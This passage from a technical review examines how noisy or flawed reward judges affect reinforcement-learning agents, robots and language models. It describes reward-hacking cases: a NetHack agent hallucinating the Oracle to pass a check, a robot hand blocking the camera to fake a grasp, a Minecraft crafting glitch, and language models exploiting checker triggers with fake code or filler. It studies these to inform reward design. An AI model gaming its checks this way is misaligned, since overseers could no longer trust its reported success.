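In Crafter, Huang and colleagues gave the agent a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond and found that the list itself held the agent back. For example, it didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Pixl2R's precision on test recordings was 0.98 in Crafter and only 0.70 in Minigrid, yet its agents fell below plain PPO by similar amounts, 44% in Crafter and 50% in Minigrid. If label errors were the main cause in both, the loss in Crafter should have been much smaller, unless the judge was far less accurate on what the agents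 saw than on the test recordings.

Noise probably hurt performance in Crafter as well. Huang and colleagues point out that the original ELLM system relied on a hand-written judge there, and without it did worse than an agent with no added reward. But ELLM got its instructions from a language model during play rather than from a fixed list. Running a perfect judge on the fixed list would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the list.

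### BiMI: paying once, and less for frequent signals

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called BiMI ("binary mutual information"). Its first part replaces the running similarity reward with a single reward, which the system gives when the similarity between the agent's recent behaviour and the instruction reaches a threshold $\hat q$. The system then moves to the next instruction.

To set $\hat q$, the researchers score correctly matched pairs of recordings and instructions and choose a threshold that at least 90% of them pass. This limits false negatives to about 10% but doesn't control the false-positive rate, which depends on the scores of mismatched pairs. Both rates can change once the agent produces observations unlike the recordings.

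The second part lowers the payment for instructions that fire often. Let $s(l_k)$ be the share of steps at which instruction $l_k$ passes the threshold, measured on episodes from the previous version of the policy. Dividing by the total for all instructions gives

$$p(l_k) = \frac{s(l_k)}{\sum_j s(l_j)}$$

and the reward for behaviour $\tau$ is

$$r(\tau, l_k) = \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{sim}(\tau,l_k) \ge \hat q\} - p(l_k),\ 0\big)$$

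where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The subtraction is a simplified form of mutual information. A signal that fires whatever the agent does carries little information about its behaviour.

If "climb the ladder" accounts for 80% of firings, its reward is only 0.2. However, $p(l_k)$ is a share of firings, not a false-positive rate. Suppose there are ten instructions and the judge wrongly approves all of them at every step. Each has a 10% share, so each still gets a reward of 0.9. Conversely, an instruction responsible for every firing gets no reward, even if the agent carried it out each time.

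These are the results, with "Bi" for the single payment alone:

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R with Bi | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with Bi | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

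In Minigrid, BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score, and both reward models then outscored plain PPO. Most of the gain came from giving the reward only once. With the novelty bonus added, the two scored 57.7 and 56.2, barely above the 55.5 from the bonus alone, and the differences are about the size of the reported spread or smaller. BiMI stopped the reward models from doing harm there, but they added almost nothing to the bonus.

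The judge became useful in Montezuma's Revenge. BiMI alone changed little, but with the novelty bonus it raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267 and 0.279. On the percentage scale, that is like reliably completing five instructions out of 97 instead of three. The agents also fetched the first room's key more often, and rewards for falling off cliffs nearly disappeared. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rare rewards gave the agent fixed points to learn from, while the bonus kept it exploring in between. In this game, the original judge's errors left the agent no worse off than it would have been without a judge, but they kept it from getting the help that a cleaner signal could have given.

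In Crafter, BiMI lowered both scores, from 9.4 to 8.0 and from 10.8 to 9.4, although the one-time reward alone had raised them slightly. The researchers attribute this to the subtraction, which penalises correct signals that recur because survival requires repeating some tasks, such as drinking water. Even the best combination scored 13.1, well below plain PPO's 16.8. This is consistent with the instruction list being at fault, since filtering the judge's errors can't fix the list.

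BiMI changes the size of the reward as well as its accuracy. The agent now receives at most 1 per instruction, down from about 2, and a smaller reward from the judge interferes less with the novelty bonus even if the judge is wrong just as often. Scaling down the original similarity scores would show how much of the improvement comes from the smaller reward alone.

### The agent that wouldn't open the chest

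Sancaktar and colleagues also tested SENSEI in KeyChest, a MiniHack task in which the agent must find a key in a maze of rooms and use it to open a chest. They trained one version of the agent on the predicted interest score alone, without the uncertainty bonus. This version often reached the chest with the key, but then hovered around the chest. It didn't see the task's reward during training, and it collected much less of that reward than the full version did.

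Standing at the closed chest with the key is an interesting state, and most people would label it as GPT-4 did, so the label doesn't show that GPT-4 mistook the chest for an open one. The agent receives reward for as long as it stays in that state, and opening the chest ends the episode, so it has a reason to wait. The agent beside the dungeon exit had the same reason, although its rewards came from incorrect labels. A more accurate judge wouldn't fix this, and might make the agent wait at the chest more consistently.

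The agent's behaviour also depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the scores, which the labels don't determine. If even the chest's score were negative, the same error-free labels could produce an agent that opens the chest as soon as it can to end the episode.

The uncertainty bonus helps because hovering soon becomes predictable, while the result of opening the chest is still unknown. But this incentive should weaken as the world model learns what happens when the chest opens. With enough training, the agent might return to hovering unless the designer also changed how the reward treats the end of an episode.

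The same version of the agent failed in KeyRoom because it explored poorly. It often picked up the key but rarely found the door. The reward model gives a higher score for standing at the door with the key than for having just picked it up, so the agent would have got more reward by searching further. In KeyChest, by contrast, it had already found the behaviour that gets the most reward.

Rewards that are each correct can also add up to the wrong behaviour in environments without a learned judge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. In one of them, agents in the strategy game StarCraft II received a reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that recharged, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of finishing the enemies off. Each reward was for real damage,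 but the reward the designers had chosen let agents score higher by not winning.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

Hand-written rules can also be wrong. In NetHack's Oracle task, the agent has to find the Oracle several levels down the dungeon. A hand-written check counts the task as complete when the Oracle appears next to the agent. Earlier agents had almost never passed this check, but an agent trained on both Motif's reward and the success reward passed it in about 30% of episodes, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues.

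The agent hardly ever left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, after which other monsters kept changing their appearance at random. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it, even when the monster attacked. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle and the check marked the task complete.

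Avoiding combat mattered because every turn gave the monster another chance to take on the right appearance. Suppose it took a new form each turn, chosen evenly from 400 possibilities. After 200 turns, it would have looked like the Oracle at least once with a probability of

$$1 - \left(\frac{399}{400}\right)^{200} \approx 39\%$$

Killing the monster would have ended the sequence.

So the check had an exploitable false positive, even though the rule is deterministic. An audit based on ordinary play would probably have missed it, because agents rarely eat a yellow mold and then stand peacefully beside another monster. The measured false-positive rate would have been close to zero and $J$ close to 1.

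The mistake was there for earlier agents too, but they couldn't exploit it, and an agent trained on the success reward alone didn't discover the trick. Motif's reward taught the agent to fight, explore and stay alive, which are useful for finding the real Oracle but are also what the loophole requires. Dharna and colleagues report that Motif's designers suspected this stronger exploration exposed the loophole. In another version, the designers closed it by not counting success while the agent was hallucinating. The agent succeeded less often but still did well.

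A more capable agent isn't always more likely to exploit a bad reward rule. Dharna and colleagues describe OpenAI's VPT project, which pretrained Minecraft agents on videos of people playing and rewarded them for obtaining items such as a crafting table. If an agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed its inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in the inventory without being made. The agent got the reward but couldn't use the item.

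An agent pretrained on a broad set of videos exploited this glitch and didn't progress to better tools. One pretrained on the first few minutes of play, in which people make tables and simple tools properly, avoided it. Real tools lead to further rewards, so an agent that knows how to make them gets more reward by ignoring the glitch. In NetHack, the loophole gave the full reward for the task and was easier than doing the task properly. Greater skill can lead an agent away from a false reward, but only if doing the task properly brings more reward in the long run.

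A novelty bonus doesn't make label errors, but it can also fail if its rule for measuring novelty doesn't match what the designer means by novelty. Dharna and colleagues recount the case of an agent playing Pokémon Red, which its developer rewarded for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent left the first room quickly but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different screens. Requiring a larger difference between screens fixed the problem.

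### Robots judged by what the camera sees

In a project by Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips of a simulated robot hand, filmed from a single camera, and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. Christiano's team added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. Vision-language models may be open to the same trick, since the *FailBench* audit found their judgments close to chance when success depended on contact.

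The robot in *VLAW* trained on verdicts from a vision-language model, but it didn't search for the highest-scoring behaviour. It imitated attempts that the judge had accepted. Suppose a fraction $s$ of attempts succeed and the robot copies the accepted ones perfectly. Its new success rate $s'$ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1-\rho_-}{\rho_+}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The robot started with a success rate of 46%. At the error rates measured for the judge's plain yes-or-no answers, one round of perfect imitation would raise this to 57% and a second to 67%. With the hypothetical stricter threshold described earlier, which accepted 12 successes and 2 failures, a single round would raise it to 81%. Learning by imitation therefore depends on the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for successes to its acceptance rate for failures.

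After two rounds, the real robot averaged 86.8% success across tasks such as stacking blocks, scooping snacks and wiping a whiteboard. A robot that imitated only successful real attempts averaged 75.2%. Each figure comes from 250 test attempts, so the 11.6-point gap is more than three times its standard error, ignoring variation between training runs. The judge's labels were evidently good enough to make the extra simulated attempts useful.

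Some false positives in such a system come from the videos being judged. *VLAW* generates its extra attempts as videos from a learned world model, and the judge may correctly report that a video shows a success that would never happen in reality. A better judge couldn't fix this error. A world model trained only on expert demonstrations predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had really failed. Adding the robot's own attempts, including failures, to its training data reduced this to 1 of 20.

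Imitation also gives an agent less opportunity to exploit the judge, since it can only copy attempts it already makes. Repeating the process weakens this protection. Suppose 5% of the robot's attempts fail in a way that the judge always accepts, while the judge accepts only 68% of real successes. Each round of perfect imitation makes these failures about 1.47 times as common relative to successes, and after six rounds the failures would outnumber the successes. *VLAW* ran only two rounds and mixed in new real attempts, which were labelled for success or failure each time the robot was reset, so the judge alone never determined what the robot learned.

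## Language models trained with imperfect checkers

Much of the evidence on reward noise comes from language models trained on mathematics and programming problems. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a checker (the judge in this setting) marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). The checker may be a rule that compares the final answer with an answer key, a set of tests that runs a program, or another language model. GRPO, described earlier, turns each mark into an advantage, which is how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average cancels a constant false-positive rate. Each answer gets only one mark, so the model can't collect extra false rewards by taking longer.

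These experiments offer the best control over reward noise because there is an answer key, which doesn't exist for what is interesting in a robot's camera image. The researchers can add whatever errors they like to the reward and still measure the model's true accuracy throughout training.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python programming problems and randomly flipped the marks given to its solutions. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps per run, and tested the model on 594 other problems. Before training, it solved 12.8% of these on its first attempt.

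| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training | Share of the clean gain | Predicted starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 72% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 22% | 23% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |

The last column comes from their equation for the average update, evaluated at the model's starting accuracy. It is only a rough guide, since it gives the second and third rows the same speed. It does predict that false positives will do more harm than false negatives at equal $J$, because false positives make the rewards more variable while most answers are still wrong.

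Rad and colleagues connect the difference to the end of training, when the share of bad answers falls faster if there are no false negatives. But that would favour the checker with false positives, and they found the opposite. The early phase is a better explanation. The difference is also small, about eight problems out of 594.

When $J$ was negative, the model lost more ability than the theory predicted. At $J=-0.1$, the theory predicted that the model would get worse at about 7% of the clean learning speed, but the model lost nearly all its ability and solved only 0.16% of the problems. One possible reason is that a failing model writes longer answers. The training software gives no reward to answers over the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further.

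False negatives can become more harmful than false positives once a model is mostly right. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B, another open model, on sums with several decimal numbers. It reached 93.5% accuracy with a perfect checker, 87.4% with 50% false positives and 80.0% with 50% false negatives. The same equation predicts this order near the end of training. At 90% accuracy, it implies that a model learns less than half as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. However, a smaller Qwen model did slightly better with false negatives (84.1%) than with false positives (82.2%).

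"Rate, not fate" also needs a qualification that matters in practice. Designers often add a penalty for moving away from the initial model, to keep training stable. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a share of bad answers $p^*$ strictly between 0 and 1. For a simple split into good and bad answers,

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - \frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p^*)}\,p^*(1-p^*)$$

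where $p_0$ is the initial share, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose half the answers are bad at first and $\eta/\beta$ is 10. With a perfect checker, the model ends up with 7% bad answers. With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives it ends up with 16%, and training for longer won't improve on that.

### How much noise can a model tolerate?

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes the most striking claim of tolerance to noise. They flipped the marks for whole questions, so every right answer to a flipped question earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 maths problems and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model's score started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with accurate marks. With 40% of questions flipped ($J = 0.2$), it still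 peaked at 72.02%. With 50% flipped ($J = 0$), training failed.

Flipping whole questions was not necessarily harsher than flipping single marks, because the model had little chance to learn which questions were affected. It saw at most about 19,200 of the questions in the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues plot. What it learned from the correctly marked majority could outweigh what it learned from the rest.

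In a second experiment, the same researchers ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases common in careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Its score peaked at 70.21%, so most of the rise from 5% didn't depend on information about which answers were right. The model peaked 5.6 points higher when trained with accurate marks, and 1.8 points higher when 40% of the marks were flipped. By that comparison, the noise removed about two-thirds of the benefit of checking answers, which makes the tolerance look less impressive. The fraction is rough because these are peak scores and each point represents only five problems.

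Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning the model acquired in pretraining, its earlier training on large amounts of text. If so, weaker models should be more fragile, which fits Gupta and Joshi's report that Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed with 30% of questions flipped. The theory predicts only slower learning in that case, since $J$ was 0.4. Llama's low initial success rate can't fully explain the collapse, because Qwen also started at about 5%. However, Qwen may have improved beyond that rate much sooner.

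Lv and colleagues say that flipping individual marks hardly counts as noise, because it only thins out the reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found the reverse. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because the training compares answers within a group. If a model gets all eight answers to a question right, flipping the whole group leaves eight equal marks and no update. Flipping each mark with a probability of 10% creates a false contrast between the answers 57% of the time. PPO doesn't compare answers within a group, so the two results needn't conflict.

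Training tolerated less noise from learned reward models, which are closer to the rewards that exploring agents receive. Lv and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of helpfulness, stopping at accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the resulting answers to 200 questions. Training with the 85% model gave a net win rate of 4 percentage points over training with the 75% model, which is within sampling error, but about 25 points over training with the 65% model.

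The least accurate reward model also had a lower score variance than the best one (0.07 compared with 0.19). Inaccuracy and low variance could both have hurt training, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Adding a small reward for reasoning phrases when a score was low cut the 25-point gap to 8 without increasing the variance, which suggests that low variance wasn't the only problem.

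### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The phrase reward eventually failed, as the model kept adding steps and revisiting its work until it ran out of space before giving an answer. Gupta and Joshi trace the general problem to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who showed that optimising a learned reward model eventually worsens performance on the intended goal.

Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in their arithmetic task. Their checker was correct except when an answer had a chosen feature, or trigger. These are the accuracies after training:

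| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a word typical of ordinary explanations | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a word typical of computer code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training with the format error was slower at first, but the models learned to avoid the format and caught up. When the checker rejected every answer in English, nearly all right answers went unrewarded at the start, so $J$ was close to zero. Qwen still learned to earn the reward by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by adding repetitive filler that got past the language detector. A model can overcome a systematic false negative if it can change the feature of its answers that causes it. If a checker rejected every answer to a class of questions,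 the model would have nothing to learn from on those questions.

False positives caused a plateau or a collapse, depending on the behaviour that came with the trigger. When the trigger was the explanatory word, the models still reasoned properly, but once nearly all answers contained it, nearly all earned a reward of 1, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. When the trigger was the word related to code, the models wrote fake programs and made up the output. Training reinforced this habit, and the models lost their ability to do the sums.

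To predict which outcome a trigger would have, the researchers measured what they call its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers with the trigger would have had under a perfect checker. A positive value means that these answers tend to be better than average. The researchers tested OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases, each present in 5% to 15% of its initial answers, and trained a separate model for each phrase.

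Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage also tended to cause a plateau, because they spread along with the correct answers that contained them. Rare phrases with a negative one died out. In two of the published examples, the conditional advantages were almost the same (−0.13 and −0.14), but the initial frequencies were 12.8% and 5.9%. The model trained with the more common phrase ended with a true reward of 0.02, and the other with 0.89.

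A result by Rad and colleagues may explain why frequency matters so much. In their model of GRPO, when there are several ways of answering correctly, the one that is most likely at the start eventually replaces the others. The calculation depends only on which answers earn a reward, so a wrong behaviour that the checker always accepts can replace the correct ones if it starts out more common than each of them.

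The effect on training also depended on how reliably the checker made the error. When it accepted the code-related word only 80% of the time, training was badly delayed but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error. An answer with the word then earned half a reward on average, compared with a full reward for a correct answer, so using the word became a disadvantage as accuracy improved.

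These effects cannot be predicted from a checker's initial error rate. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepted nearly correct sums so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. It then made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimation. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never produced the code-related word, so the most harmful error in the table did not harm it.

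In another experiment, a perfect checker replaced the faulty one at regular intervals. Using it on one training step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so all further learning came from the steps with the perfect checker.

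Real checkers have produced the same range of outcomes. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language-model judge until 94% of its outputs were a short stock phrase. In another experiment, on a set of maths problems, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. By contrast, incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on new problems. The models had evidently not learned to produce more of the programs that the tests wrongly passed.

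### What corrections can fix

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction for known error rates to language models. The correction subtracts a constant from every mark and divides the result by another, but GRPO's normalisation cancels both operations. With three accepted answers out of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.29 whether or not the designer corrects the marks first. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after the normalisation step.

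They also propose a second method, the forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_-$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho_-$ and rejected answers a weight of $\rho_- - 1$. With 30% false negatives, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7, so the average weight for right answers is $0.7\times0.3-0.3\times0.7=0$. If the false-positive rate is 10%, the average for wrong answers is $0.1\times0.3-0.9\times0.7=-0.6$, which is $-J$. The update therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and right answers gain the probability that wrong ones lose.

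During training, a small language model rechecks a random sample of rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate. Suppose a rule accepts 60 of 100 answers, and the model rechecks 4 of the 40 rejected answers and overturns one rejection. That implies about 10 wrongly rejected answers and a false-negative rate of 10 out of 70, or 14%. The estimate assumes that every answer the rule accepted was correct.

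The two forward weights always differ by 1, so they are the original marks minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of this kind of update, so the uncorrected marks already gave the right average direction. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. It may also help by using groups that GRPO ignores. If a checker rejects all eight answers, GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction makes all eight less likely.

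Cai and colleagues report results under planted noise close to those from training with accurate marks. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the errors depended on the format of the answer. With real checkers, the correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points. The rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, so $J$ was already about 0.9 and the correction had little to recover.

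The correction failed in an experiment by Zhu and Kang, which Gupta and Joshi also summarise. Zhu and Kang replaced correct entries in the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. On those questions, right answers always earned 0 and the wrong answer in the key always earned 1, while the marks on all other questions were accurate. The forward correction didn't help even with the true error rates, because it treats a given mark the same way on every question, and an average error rate describes neither group of questions. Accuracy over five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

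The answer key was meant to be completely wrong, but 16.4% of its answers were correct, which partly explains the surprisingly small loss of 9.8 points. Pretraining probably matters as well. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used similar labels, giving each question the most common wrong answer from 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were corrupted. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the mistakes.

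### Random rewards that seemed to work

If a reward is random, $J$ is zero and a model should learn nothing from it. Shao and colleagues reported an exception in *Spurious Rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

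Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update may change a probability. If the limit is 20%, a continuation with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random updates may therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

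Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes the role of clipping and points to the strength of the model instead. It finds the bias from clipping too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. The analysis by Rad and colleagues supports the finding about clipping, because it shows no first-order effect from clipping when training steps are small. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers some support for the finding about other model families. Llama-3.1-8B improved with spurious rewards on two types of logic puzzle, and a preference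 for code can't explain that result because the model almost never used code before or after training.

Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Contamination could account for what the model already knew, but not for how training brings that knowledge out when the reward carries no information. For MATH-500, contamination is the better-supported explanation because it accounts for the smaller gain on newer problems. The effect is not general among Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn with half its questions flipped, and the 3B model gained only 0.6 points on programming problems at $J=0$. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models.

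The dispute affects much of the other evidence, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used Qwen. Most tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. From all 58 studies in the survey, they conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. The experiments on robots and games also fit that conclusion, but a figure such as "40% noise is tolerable" describes one model on one kind of task.

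### From single answers to exploring agents

How often a trigger occurs initially should also matter for exploring agents. This would explain why an agent trained only on success never found NetHack's hallucination trick, while one trained to fight and survive did. How reliably a trigger produces a wrong verdict should matter too. If the judge misreads a view of the closed drawer half the time, that view should do much less harm when distillation averages the verdicts than when the reward model memorises a mistaken one.

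Occasional true checks, such as a person inspecting some episodes, could also help an exploring agent. But the designer would need to know which error was present to choose how often to check, because a collapse required far more checks than a plateau.

The protection against a constant false-positive rate carries over only if each episode gets a single mark or all episodes are equally long.

A pretrained language model also has abilities that a robot's new policy lacks. Without training the Qwen model, Egashira and colleagues raised its accuracy on the arithmetic task from 20.6% to 53.3% just by making its choice of words less random. That is half the improvement it later got from training with a perfect checker. A noisy reward can be enough to bring out an existing skill but too weak to teach a new one, so experiments on language models probably overstate how much noise a robot learning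 from scratch can tolerate.

The largest difference is that a language model can produce a right answer from the first training step, without having to explore a world. In the arithmetic task it did so about one time in five, so correct answers competed with the triggers from the beginning. A robot that has never opened the drawer, but can already produce a view that the judge mistakes for an open one, receives only false rewards until it learns to open the drawer through exploration.
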